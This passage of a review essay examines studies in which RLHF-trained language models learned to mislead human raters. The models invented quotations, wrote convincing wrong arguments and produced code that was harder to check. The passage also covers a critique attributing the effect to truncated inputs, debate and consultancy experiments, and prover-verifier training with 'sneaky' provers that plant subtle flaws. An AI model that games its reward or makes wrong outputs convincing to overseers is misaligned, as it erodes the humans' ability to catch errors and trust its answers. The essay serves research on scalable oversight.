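The trained policy's code was also harder to read. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and more branching paths. In one problem, the starting policy put its main step into a function called "check", where a rater could quickly find the mistake. The trained policy used nested loops and no helper function. The rater couldn't follow the logic and relied on tests instead, and the program passed all the tests the rater used. It passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting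 policy's program.

Raters often looked first for a familiar kind of mistake, such as code that reads past the end of a list. The trained policy made fewer of these mistakes, so this shortcut no longer worked, although avoiding them is also an improvement.

In some cases the trained policy's program was the better of two wrong ones. On one problem, the starting policy's program passed none of the benchmark's tests and the trained policy's passed 26.8%. A rater would have had good reason to prefer the second, but the gold label for both is "incorrect". Part of the rise in the false positive rate for programs may therefore come from programs that were closer to working.

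### Effort and individual raters

Tired or careless raters could have produced the same numbers, so Wen and colleagues measured effort. Programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (an average of 558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. Reading raters used the full three minutes for both policies, which rules out a drop in effort but also means the limit stopped them from spending longer on arguments they found harder to assess.

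The error rate also rose for most individual raters: 76% with the general reward, 71% with the task-specific reward, and 90% (nine of the ten programmers) with programs. A paired t-test of whether the average rater's increase could be due to chance gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The last is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, which is unsurprising with ten people.

Raters also became more confident in their mistakes. Those on the reading questions more often accepted a wrong answer with 100% confidence. Programming raters mostly moved to 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew how easy it is to miss a bug. The pay scheme makes the exact levels hard to interpret, but keeping only the most confident verdicts would not have avoided the problem on the reading questions.

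Wen and colleagues then tried a software check called a probe, a small classifier that looks for signs of an incorrect output in a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had used such a probe on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code after a trigger. The probe scored 99.3% on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. A modified version did little better than chance on the wrong programs from the trained policy, so success at catching deliberately planted faults was a poor guide to whether the method would catch these.

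### Rewarding correct answers instead

If the flaws in the rewards caused the problem, rewards without those flaws should cause less of it. Wen and colleagues tested this by training more policies on true correctness. They rewarded the reading policy only for choosing the right option, and the programming policy only for passing all the benchmark's tests. Raters then judged outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions in each task.

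Correctness rose, which shows that the training method could improve a policy when the reward was based on correctness. The false positive rate rose much less than it had with the human-like rewards. Approval rose only slightly in one task and fell in the other.

On the reading questions, the reward did not depend on the argument, so the policy got better at choosing answers but did not learn to explain its choices. Raters found the explanations unconvincing and often answered "unsure", which counted as rejection. Raters on the programming questions became more confident, and their confidence matched actual correctness more closely.

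Of all the results, this one is the closest to a choice between two rewards. A developer who picked the reward that raised approval more would have chosen the one that made the policy more convincing over the one that made it more correct. The comparison is rough, since the control used fewer questions and nobody judged the two trained policies against each other. A developer could also reward good explanations along with correct answers, and approval and correctness might then rise together. But the developer could not have learned from the approval rates alone that the less popular reward had produced the more accurate policy.

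### Does the result carry over to side-by-side review?

Wen and colleagues acknowledge three limits. They studied only two kinds of task, though they expect the result to extend to other tasks where people have similar weaknesses. All their raters were experienced, so the study can't show how more or less capable people would have done. And the raters only judged whether an output was correct, which leaves open whether they would be harder to mislead if they gave another form of feedback, such as choosing between two outputs.

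There is reason to expect the same result in the experiment itself, because the general reward came from side-by-side votes, and training on it made wrong answers more convincing to people who judged them one at a time. The qualities voters favoured when comparing two answers seem to have appealed to these raters too. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a theoretical account of a related process, in which a bias in people's pairwise choices leads the reward model to favour agreeing with the user over being correct, and training then amplifies that preference.

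If raters judge the two outputs independently and prefer whichever they would have accepted on its own, as assumed earlier, the false positive rates roughly predict how often the trained policy would win. On questions that both policies got wrong, it would win 73% of untied comparisons in each of the reading setups and 69% in programming. These rates are about the same as the experts' 70% preference for research plans from a trained policy, although here neither output is correct. The advantage would be smaller across all questions. If each tie counts as half a win, the trained policy's win rate is 50% plus half the rise in approval, or 55% and 53% in the reading setups and 57% in programming.

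Comparing two outputs could weaken the effect when they contradict each other. On a reading question, the rater can weigh the case for each option. If two programs give different results for the same input, the rater can tell that at least one has a bug without working out the right result. But these advantages disappear when the outputs agree. On every reading question that both policies got wrong, they chose the same option, so a rater comparing them could only have judged which argued better for it.

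Researchers disagree about whether comparing outputs makes judges more or less accurate. *The Comparative Trap* (2024) tested language models as judges on pairs of outputs designed to mislead them. The models scored 36% when they compared the two outputs, 40% when they reasoned before comparing, and 52% when they rated each output separately. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) instead reports that a language model rated candidate answers better when it saw them together, and cites a 2008 study that found the same benefit with human annotators. The two findings could both be true if comparison makes a judge more sensitive to whatever differs between the outputs, which would help when they differ in quality and hurt when they differ in persuasiveness.

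Scoring responses in pairs and scoring them alone can give different results. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored pairs of responses from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared the order with the one implied by scores given to each response alone. The two disagreed on 58% of 500 pairs, close to the roughly 61% that random scoring would produce if ties count as a separate verdict. The researchers suggest that annotators attend to different qualities when they see two responses at once. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that qualified people also contradicted their own preferences from one comparison to another, particularly on harder questions.

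### Citations as a test of persuasion

Citations resemble the invented and selective quotations that misled the reading raters, and several studies show how they influence side-by-side votes. *Search Arena* (2025) collected public votes on pairs of answers from models that search the web. In a statistical model of those votes, irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as citations that supported the claim beside them (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Voters seem to have given answers credit for citations they did not open.

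In *SciArena* (2025), which collected votes on questions about scientific literature, voters clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. Length also influenced them less, with a coefficient of 0.14 compared with 0.33 in *Search Arena*. Side-by-side review therefore does not always reward false support, and the results may depend on who votes and what they are asking about.

How easily a rater can check a citation may matter too. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people penalised answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list. They also preferred fewer citations, from a wider range of sources. A reader can spot a mismatched reference on the page, but has to read the source to find out whether it supports a claim, and the raters in the reading task had no time to do that.

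A small study suggests that side-by-side raters can often pick the more correct answer when they have the relevant material. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators compared two policies' final answers with the source context on screen. They called 39 of 96 comparisons a tie. In the other 57, they preferred the answer with the higher correctness score 41 times, or 72% (95% confidence interval 59% to 82%). That rate is well above chance, though the correctness score came from a language model, not gold labels. Also, no one had trained the policies on a reward that imitated these annotators, so their answers were less likely to contain errors that the annotators would miss.

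## Code review and partial replication of the QuALITY experiment

Chandna and colleagues originally planned to repeat the experiment with AI feedback in place of human feedback. To check that they could reproduce the original result, they first reran the reading task with the general reward. The reward again rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But each of their trained policies gave one letter, either A or B, on about 98% of questions. The starting policy that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time, which they had not known.

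A policy that answers B to nearly every question is probably making little use of the story. Chandna and colleagues searched the code for something to explain this pattern. They posted their findings in December 2025 and presented them at the 2026 ICLR conference.

### Stories cut after 482 tokens

The training code kept only the first 482 tokens of each story, roughly 360 words. Since the passages average about 5,000 tokens, the policy usually received about a tenth of a story and had to answer a question about the whole. Llama-2-7B accepts at most 4,096 tokens, so some cutting was unavoidable, but the code kept less than an eighth of that limit.

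To estimate how often the cut removed the answer, Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full story, the shortened story, the question and both options, and asked whether the shortened story was enough to settle the question unambiguously. GPT-4o judged the shortened story insufficient in about 86–88% of cases. This is one model's opinion, but GPT-4o chose the right answer from the full story 92–95% of the time, and an error of a few points would change little.

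If a share k of the questions is answerable and the policy guesses on the rest, its best possible accuracy is

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2.

With k between 0.12 and 0.14, that comes to 56% or 57%. The starting policy was already at about 52%, so even perfect training could have added only about five points.

The limit is not strict, because the wording of a question and its options can give hints. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested people and language models on some of QuALITY's harder questions without giving them any text or argument. People chose correctly 60% of the time, and the models 48%.

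### Why only the argument could earn more reward

The reward models did not receive the story either. They saw only the question, the two options, and the policy's answer and argument. An appendix table by Wen and colleagues lists the training inputs but omits the story for both the reward models and the policy. The code did give the policy part of the story, so readers could not tell from the table which of the two was trained without it.

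Two stories could have the same opening, question and two answer options, but A could be right for one and B for the other because of something that happens near the end. The policy and the reward model each receive identical input for both stories, so the policy has no basis for answering them differently, and the reward model gives the same response the same score. Whichever option the policy learns to choose will be right for one story and wrong for the other.

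Training can still raise the reward, because the score depends on how the argument reads. A coherent argument with apt quotations can score higher than a muddled one, and an invented quotation can score as high as a real one. The reward also doesn't fall if the policy always picks the same letter and improves only its argument for it, which may be why the policies in the reruns ended up answering A or B almost every time.

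The two omissions cause different problems. A reward model that had the story could still penalise invented quotations even if the policy lacked it. If only the reward model lacked the story, the policy could find the right answer, but it would earn more reward for giving it only if right answers were easier to argue for convincingly.

### The corrected run

Chandna and colleagues then trained a new policy on a reward model of the general kind, with three main changes. They replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, which accepts up to 128,000 tokens. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They had the policy reason before answering, whereas the original policy chose an answer first and then justified it. They also rewrote the reward model's prompt to ask whether the answer was correct and to warn against trusting any quotation that did not match the story word for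 word.

Reward and accuracy now rose together. Accuracy went from 49% to 72%, whereas the original experiment showed no gain. Chandna and colleagues also report a training curve that runs from 36% to 70%. Guessing would score 50%, so many early responses probably contained no usable answer, and some of the gain came from learning to finish within the length limit. By the end, the policy split its answers fairly evenly between A and B.

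The new model or the new prompts could have produced this improvement without the story. To check, Chandna and colleagues kept both but cut the policy's stories again and withheld the story from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the 23-point gain depended on access to the story.

The same test weakens one of their claims. They define reward hacking as reward going up while accuracy goes down, and they attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the two omissions. Yet accuracy did not fall in this test, even with both omissions restored. Either the new model or the new prompts must have prevented the fall, and they did not test which. They reply that the original result is fragile in either case. That is fair, but the original fall was only about two points. A policy that gets more reward while its accuracy stays at chance has much the same problem as one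 whose accuracy falls from 52% to 50%.

The replication was limited because each run took eight A100 GPUs about three days, and the replicators could do only one run at a time. They did not retrain a policy on the task-specific reward, although they see no reason why it would avoid the same faults.

### The control run on true correctness

In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the policy only for choosing the right option, and correctness on the reading task increased. This seems at first to contradict the claim that the policy cannot find the answers, because such a policy should not be able to learn to give them.

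The two results are compatible if the increase was modest. Wen and colleagues mention no change to the policy's input for this run, so the policy presumably read the same shortened stories. But the reward now came from the answer key, which reflects the whole story. The policy could gain several points by learning to use the openings that did contain the answer, along with any hints in the options. A much larger gain would suggest that the openings were more informative than GPT-4o judged.

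The increase could not have ruled out the truncation, since a policy with very little to read can still improve a little.

In the control, the false positive rate rose much less than with the human-like rewards, even though the policy presumably knew just as little about the stories. Cutting the stories was therefore not enough to make wrong answers much more convincing. That also required a reward for convincing arguments, which supports Wen and colleagues' view that flaws in the reward were responsible. The control doesn't show whether the important flaw was a weakness in the human votes or the absence of the story.

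| Run | Policy's copy of the story | Reward | Accuracy on reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, general reward | First 482 tokens | Reward model without the story | About 52% to 50% |
| Original authors' control | Presumably first 482 tokens | Answer key | Rose |
| Corrected run | Full | Reward model with the story | 49% to 72% |
| Corrected run with omissions restored | Shortened | Reward model without the story | Near chance |
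| Not run by either team | Full | Reward model without the story | Unknown |

### The authors' reply

The version that Chandna and colleagues posted in December 2025 includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who argue that withholding the story from the reward model imitates real supervision. In their view, people with limited time cannot check a long source for every answer they judge, so a reward that imitates them should have the same weakness. The raters in Wen and colleagues' own study did not have time to read the whole passage.

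This defence works best for the task-specific reward, whose training labels came from the study by Khan and colleagues. The judges in that study had not read the stories, so there is a good reason not to give the story to a reward model that imitates them.

Wen and colleagues reply that truncation is common in popular training libraries, including the one they used. The largest AI companies may be able to afford to train on long texts, but many others still cut their inputs. A developer could easily leave a length limit in place without noticing, and Wen and colleagues think it is valuable to study how such details affect the people who later judge the outputs.

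They also reject the charge that they engineered the misleading behaviour. They say the flaws in the reward were part of the design, but they never prompted the policy to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They argue that if using an exploitable reward counts as intentionally causing the behaviour, then so does training on ROUGE or on human preferences. They add that the reward models' flaws differ enough from people's that nobody could assume the same tricks would work on both.

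The argument about limited time justifies a judge who knows less than the policy, but not a policy that sees only the start of the story. Truncation may be common, but cutting so much that most questions become unanswerable is a more serious fault. Developers who tracked accuracy on a two-option task would probably investigate a policy that stayed at 50%. The claim that the flaws were deliberate also fits poorly with the original paper, in which Wen and colleagues contrasted their work with a study that used "brittle rewards designed to be hacked" and described their own training as standard practice.

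### What judges had in the debate studies

To support withholding the story, the reply cites Khan and colleagues and an earlier study, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). In both studies, judges without access to the story answered QuALITY questions after hearing arguments from experts who had the full text.

Michael and colleagues used human experts, most of them from New York University's debating team. Two experts defended opposite answers in turns of up to 750 characters, which could include up to 250 characters of exact quotation. The software highlighted these quotations so the judge knew they were genuine. The judge could question both sides and decided when to stop, but lost a small number of points for each extra round.

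In the study by Khan and colleagues, language models argued for three rounds with a total limit of 900 words. Software checked each quotation against the story and marked it as verified or unverified, and the researchers told judges to trust only the verified ones. The researchers trained 30 people as judges and kept 21.

Both studies also tested consultancy, in which a single expert defends one answer, which is right half the time. Michael and colleagues describe this as a worst-case version of RLHF, because the judge hears from one unreliable expert and nobody points out the expert's errors.

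| Judge | Access to the story | Check on quotations | Opposing argument | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate (Michael and colleagues) | None | Certified | Yes | 84% |
| People, consultancy (Michael and colleagues) | None | Certified | No | 74% |
| People, debate (Khan and colleagues) | None | Verified | Yes | 88% |
| People, consultancy (Khan and colleagues) | None | Verified | No | 78% |
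| People, before training (Wen and colleagues) | Full, for three minutes | Their own search | No | 57–59% |
| People, after training (Wen and colleagues) | Full, for three minutes | Their own search | No | 42–52% |

The reward models of Wen and colleagues were given no story, verified quotations or opposing argument, and could not ask questions. Khan and colleagues warn that their results apply only where debaters can supply verified evidence. Without it, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a version of the story in which that answer is right. The trained policy similarly supported a wrong answer with invented statistics. The debate studies are therefore a precedent for withholding the story from a judge only when other checks remain.

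The table also suggests that a few verified quotations may help a judge more than having three minutes to search a long text. The studies used different questions and arguers, so their results are only roughly comparable. However, Khan and colleagues chose questions from QuALITY's hard subset, which should have made their judges' task more difficult.

### Independent evidence on one-sided arguments

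A policy that gives the same letter almost every time is much like a consultant whose side was chosen by a coin toss. It argues for the right answer about half the time and gives the judge no sign of when it is doing so. Results on consultancy are therefore relevant to the original experiment as it was run, with truncation.

Khan and colleagues made their consultants more persuasive without retraining them, by generating several candidate arguments and keeping the one that a language model rated most convincing. As consultants persuaded the judge more often, the judge's accuracy fell, because the arguments for wrong answers improved more than those for right ones. The consultants had the full story and their quotations were checked, so neither truncation nor undetected fabricated quotations can explain the decline. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, not a person, but the result supports the idea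 that selecting one-sided arguments for their ability to win approval can make them more misleading.

In debates, by contrast, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate. This result may not carry over to side-by-side review. When two policies disagree, the rater does see an argument for each answer, but the policies do not respond to each other, and a debater's rebuttal may be what exposes a weak argument. Khan and colleagues cite two studies from 2022 in which one or two turns of debate did not help people with hard reading questions.

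Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 argued in place of people. They suggest that GPT-4 was not yet skilled enough at deception or argument for the format to matter, or that their prompts did not bring out its full ability. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so this result is a poor guide to current ones.

### Cut problem statements in the programming task

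The code also cut off programming problem statements at 384 tokens, but the damage was smaller. To count the affected statements, Chandna and colleagues added an end marker to each one, applied the limit and checked whether the marker was still there. It was missing from about 30% of statements, although their summary gives 35%.

The policy's programs also had a limit of 384 tokens, and a program that stops halfway will usually fail its tests, so training might have favoured dense code that fits. Missing details in a problem statement might also have encouraged extra branches to cover cases the statement left open. Dense code and extra branches would both make a program harder to read, so the limits could explain part of the loss of readability that Wen and colleagues observed.

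Chandna and colleagues did not retrain a policy on this task, and they write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. There are two good reasons to agree. First, the policy could read about two-thirds of the problems in full, and its reward came from running real tests, so the reward always carried some information about correctness. Second, in the control run, training on all the benchmark's tests, presumably under the same limits, raised correctness and made raters' confidence more accurate. If the limits alone had made programs misleading, that policy's programs should have misled raters too.

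So the programming result is now the stronger half of the original evidence. Raters' approval rose but correctness did not, even though it could have improved in that setting. However, only ten raters took part, and the reward was modeled on their own habits.

### Which claims survive

The critique most weakens the claim that RLHF left correctness flat on the reading questions. The policy had almost no way to become more correct, so its failure to improve is weak evidence about RLHF in general. When Chandna and colleagues gave a similar policy the story, it improved by more than 20 points.

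In their critique, Chandna and colleagues reproduced the automatic part of the experiment but recruited no raters, so they did not retest whether raters accept more wrong answers after the policy is trained. The increase in the false positive rate is still a valid measurement of the two original policies. The raters had the full passage, and training against a reward model that did not have it still produced arguments they were more likely to believe.

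Chandna and colleagues argue that a policy must generally exploit its reward model before it can mislead people, so fixing the exploitation should largely keep people from being misled. This may not follow, because their corrected policy still answered 28% of questions wrongly, and training may have made its arguments for those answers more convincing too.

The share of wrong answers fell from 51% before training to 28% after. If the false positive rate rose from 47% to 70%, as it did in the original study, raters would accept wrong answers in 24% of all cases before training (0.51 × 0.47) and 20% after (0.28 × 0.70). A developer who chose the trained policy would be choosing the more accurate one, but users would be less likely to notice its remaining errors.

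Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that the experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary training. They expect that the experiment's faults inflated the effect considerably.

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the human study, with or without the corrections. The most useful repeat would give the policy the full story and train two copies, one against a reward model that also has the story and one against a reward model that doesn't. This would test the situation Wen and colleagues describe in their reply, where the policy has more information than its judge. Raters could then compare the two policies' answers side by side, and the answer key would show whether they preferred the more accurate policy.

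## Forty-five seconds per solution: rewards for correctness and for checkability

Raters in the reading experiment were too willing to accept wrong answers. Raters who can't follow an output may make the opposite mistake and reject a right answer. That would count against a reward that makes a policy more accurate but harder to read. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues studied such a reward at OpenAI, using grade-school mathematics problems with known answers (*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, 2024).

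The researchers trained policies on two rewards. One depended only on whether the final answer was right. The other also depended on whether a much smaller language model, called the verifier, rated the solution as convincing. They wanted to know whether solutions that a small model can check are also more legible, meaning easier for people to check. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution, far less than the three or ten minutes that Wen and colleagues allowed or the 45 minutes that experts had for research plans.

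### Training on the answer alone

The first reward came from a program that compared the policy's final answer with the answer key. Accuracy rose well above the starting policy's, but the solutions grew longer as the policy began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible. A garbled derivation received the same reward as a clear one if its answer matched, so the only incentive for readable solutions was a small penalty for drifting from the starting policy. After about 8,000 training steps, accuracy also fell sharply because the solutions had reached the maximum length.

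### One round of checkability training

Kirchner and colleagues call the second method checkability training. The policy and the verifier both came from the GPT-4 family and had learned from human-written mathematics, but the verifier's original training had used only about a thousandth as much computation. The researchers split the problems in half, one half for each model, and then repeated the following round several times:

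1. They collect solutions from the starting policy and from the policies of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones.
2. They train a fresh verifier to give right solutions higher scores than wrong solutions to the same problem.
3. They train a fresh copy of the policy, which a prompt assigns at random to one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it explains how to solve the problem. In the "sneaky" role the prompt tells it to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, and not to point it out.
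4. The verifier scores each solution. The policy's reward depends on that score and on whether the answer suits the role, which means right for helpful and wrong for sneaky.
5. The new policy's solutions join the collection for the next round.

The sneaky role exists to improve the verifier. If a flawed solution fools the verifier in one round, the next round's training data includes similar solutions labelled as wrong. The policy then has to find a new way to fool the verifier, which took longer in later rounds.

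To calculate the reward, the researchers take several solutions to one problem, written in one role, and subtract their average score from each score. If V′ is the result, then

reward = V′ if V′ is positive and the answer suits the role,

reward = −V′ if V′ is positive and the answer doesn't suit the role,

reward = −1 if V′ is zero or negative.

The table applies this to four invented solutions with an average score of 1.

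| Answer | Verifier's score | V′ | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 4 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Wrong | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1.5 | −2.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the correct but unconvincing solution in the third row gets a lower reward than the wrong but fairly convincing one in the second. Kirchner and colleagues also tried putting correctness first, but they gave priority to convincing the verifier because training worked better that way. No contractor judged solutions from the correctness-first version.

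The size of the verifier mattered too. Training became unstable with a verifier about ten times smaller, and the solutions degenerated into repeated phrases. With a verifier as large as the policy, the policy solved problems well but wrote solutions that were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very weak verifier can't check the work at all, while a policy can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it.

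### The contractors' verdicts

In the main experiment, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements of solutions from the starting policy, from the policy trained on correctness alone (after 3,000 and 7,000 steps), and from the helpful role after each round of checkability training. Each contractor saw a balance of right and wrong solutions from every source. They could not use a calculator, scratch paper or a chatbot, and had to guess if time ran out. The researchers paid them the same whether or not their verdicts were right, and didn't tell them which verdicts were right. The researchers left out four contractors who did no better than chance.

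Contractors could reliably tell which of the starting policy's solutions were correct. They were slower and less accurate on solutions from the policy trained on correctness alone, and their accuracy fell most on problems that this policy could not reliably solve. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, reports that contractors made nearly twice as many errors after training on correctness alone. Over the rounds of checkability training, contractors became faster and more accurate on the helpful solutions, and by the end they judged these about as well as the starting policy's solutions.

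The choice of problems may have exaggerated the decline. Kirchner and colleagues drew 128 solutions per problem and excluded any problem on which all of them were right or all were wrong, about a third of the problems in each round. When a policy is accurate, this removes many of the problems it always solves. An ordinary review would include those problems, and their solutions were probably the easiest to judge.

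The researchers also marked the contractors by a slightly different standard from the one in the instructions. The contractors were told to judge the whole solution and be lenient about language, but the researchers judged solutions only by the final answer. In a sample task, the goal is to find the combined weight of five animals and a container. The solution includes the statement "the pink frog is a green toad" but adds up the weights correctly. A contractor who rejected it for that sentence would be marked wrong. Solutions with right answers and garbled working probably became more common as the policy trained on correctness alone, so some of the contractors' extra errors may have been reasonable objections to the working.

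### Sneaky solutions and the pilot study

Contractors judged the sneaky solutions only in an earlier pilot, which Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. Ten contractors had one minute per solution and worked through the rounds in order over a month. They judged a fairly high share of the sneaky solutions correctly, but that share fell over the rounds.

Everyone saw the rounds in the same order, so the fall could reflect changes in the contractors. It overstates how much subtler the flaws became if the contractors grew tired, and understates this if they improved with practice. The paper's abstract reports the fall without this warning.

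GPT-4's validity scores for small portions of each sneaky solution are better evidence. The average score rose over the rounds while the lowest score in each solution stayed very low, so the later solutions seem to have been mostly sound with one serious flaw. In one of OpenAI's examples, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The sneaky solution calculates Shawna's age as 3 × 5 instead of 3 × 3. It then correctly multiplies Shawna's age by five, which makes the father 75 instead of 45.

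The pilot also included a policy rewarded only for the verifier's score, which is close to how developers use an ordinary reward model. Contractors' accuracy on its solutions did not change significantly over three rounds. This part of the pilot has the same design flaw, so it may not be a useful comparison with the other two rewards.

### Which way hurried raters err

Kirchner and colleagues report how often contractors were right, but not how their errors split between accepting wrong solutions and rejecting right ones. That split determines which reward would win more approval. The table shows three possible splits. In each, contractors misjudge 30% of solutions from the policy trained for correctness alone and 15% from the other policy, on samples that are half right and half wrong.

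| Policy (invented numbers) | Correct | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Approval | Wrong among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkability | 60% | 85% | 15% | 57% | 11% |
| Correctness alone, mostly wrongful rejections | 80% | 50% | 10% | 42% | 5% |
| Correctness alone, evenly divided | 80% | 70% | 30% | 62% | 10% |
| Correctness alone, mostly wrongful acceptances | 80% | 90% | 50% | 82% | 12% |

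If raters mostly reject what they can't follow, the more accurate policy gets 42% approval and the less accurate one gets 57%, so the developer picks the reward that produces the less accurate policy. If the raters' errors are evenly divided, the more accurate policy still wins. A user who relied only on accepted solutions would find the fewest mistakes in the case with the lowest approval, but would also discard half of the correct answers.

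Some evidence suggests that people reject right answers when the explanations are poor. Wen and colleagues' raters often did this by answering "unsure" about answers from the reading policy trained on true correctness. The mathematics contractors could not answer "unsure", and the guesses they made when time ran out may have split more evenly.

A more recent study, *R2IF* (2026), trained three versions of a small Llama model to call software functions, each with a different reward. Eight people each assessed five tasks, scoring the reasoning of the original model and the trained versions on four qualities. The version trained on a simple binary reward scored lowest on all four. Its comprehensibility score averaged 2.73, compared with 3.15 for the original model and 4.83 for the version trained on the study's own multi-component reward.

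So training on the binary reward may have made the reasoning harder to follow, as training on correctness did in 2024. But with eight raters, the gap of 0.42 could be chance, and the study reports significance tests only between its own method and the others. The raters scored explanations, so their scores don't show which version called the right functions.

### The legibility tax

Checkability training preserved legibility, but according to OpenAI it improved accuracy only about half as much as training on correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracies at 60% for checkability training and 80% for correctness alone, which would mean that the starting policy solved about 40% of the problems.

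Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. They cite *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a 2022 post by co-author Jan Leike, which defines a performance tax as the performance a model loses when developers align it better with what people want. Leike suggests measuring the tax by the extra computation needed to recover the loss. If a developer always has to generate two outputs and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. He thinks even a 10% tax might be too much in a competitive market, so a developer would need a strong reason to accept a drop in performance from 80% to 60%.

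Making solutions legible may reduce accuracy less than these results suggest. Kirchner and colleagues could have stopped the correctness training earlier, at a less accurate but more readable policy, although they know of no principled way to choose when. They also had the policy work out the answer in the same solution that had to convince the verifier. They suggest training one model to find the answer and another to explain it.

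Kim and Lee tried this with smaller models. They trained a solver on correctness, then trained a "translator" to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier without changing the answer. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time.

| Method | Accuracy on grade-school problems |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained on correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
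| Their version of the 2024 method | 22.3% |

The loss of accuracy almost disappears, but nobody tested whether people find the translated solutions easier to check. Kim and Lee's version of the 2024 method also lost far more accuracy than the original did, so the comparison may make the translator look better than it is. They suggest that the 2024 method might do better if the policy could reason before writing its solution.

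### Two solutions side by side

The contractors judged one solution at a time. In a side-by-side review, the two policies would often both be right, and raters would then have good reason to prefer the more readable solution. Suppose the more accurate policy is right on 80% of problems and the more legible one on 60%, independently. Both are then right on 48% of problems, only the more accurate one on 32%, only the more legible one on 12%, and neither on 8%.

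Suppose also that raters always choose the right solution when exactly one is right, and otherwise prefer the more legible policy's solution 80% of the time. The more legible policy then wins

0.12 + 0.8 × (0.48 + 0.08) = 57%

of comparisons. These raters never choose a wrong solution over a right one, yet they prefer the policy that is right 20 percentage points less often. Longer time limits would not change this result, because their checking is already perfect. A separate question about which solutions are correct would. When only one solution was right, it would be the more accurate policy's in 32 cases for every 12 from its rival.

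### What a time limit measures

Given enough time, most adults could solve a grade-school problem themselves and compare answers, however poor the policy's written solution was. Contractors would then have judged nearly every solution correctly, whichever policy wrote it. The 45-second limit and the ban on scratch paper prevented this, so their accuracy mainly measured how much of a solution they could check in that time.

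If contractors judge correctly whenever they finish checking and guess otherwise, their error rate is half the share of solutions they don't finish. If errors rose from 15% to 30%, the unfinished share would have grown from 30% to 60%. Longer solutions could cause this even if every sentence were clear. The sample task about the animals is about 250 words long, including the question, and takes about a minute to read at an ordinary speed. According to the instructions, contractors may not have time to read everything.

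The experiment therefore can't separate length from clarity. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), a study of how the length of a model's response affects people's ability to find errors in it, had a similar problem. Longer responses took longer to read, so the researchers could not tell whether length, reading time or tiredness affected performance. They recommend that future studies limit or record reading time. For the mathematics solutions, a time limit proportional to word count would have helped isolate clarity.

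If contractors had more time, the gap in their accuracy should shrink, and their approval rate for each policy should approach its actual share of correct answers. On these problems, that would favour the reward for correctness alone. Contractors might still find the resulting policy's solutions tiring to check, and anyone who used the policy every day would have to spend the extra minutes too.

The short limit also stands in, imperfectly, for a harder situation, in which a model solves problems that its users can't. A hurried adult misses errors in simple arithmetic because they haven't read it all, so extra time helps them. It helps much less when someone has read every line of an advanced proof and still doesn't understand it.

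No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have assigned raters different time limits for the same outputs, but two recorded how long people took. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges saw pairs of texts and chose the one that seemed human-written. The fastest quarter of judgements, made in under 10.6 seconds, split almost evenly between the two groups of texts, while slower ones leaned towards one group. But the judges set their own pace, so those who read for longer may have been more attentive.

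In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked eighty people to read the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 wrote for grade-school problems. For a given sentence, they picked which of four earlier sentences would have changed it if removed. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The median time was 44 seconds, close to the contractors' limit, and slower answers were no more accurate. On questions where at least half the people chose the same option, that option was right only 40% of the time.

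These readers were trying to work out how the model had used its own text, which differs from checking a solution. A person can confirm that 3 × 60 is 180 without knowing which earlier sentence led the model to write it. Still, the result suggests that extra time helps only if readers can find the answer in the text.

### Reasoning from later models

Training on verifiable answers has become standard since 2024. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained a small Qwen model this way on 40 tasks in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026). They tested whether a second model could reach an unambiguous answer from the first model's reasoning. After removing the stated answer, they asked the second model for an answer twice, once with the original question and once without. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if the two answers matched.

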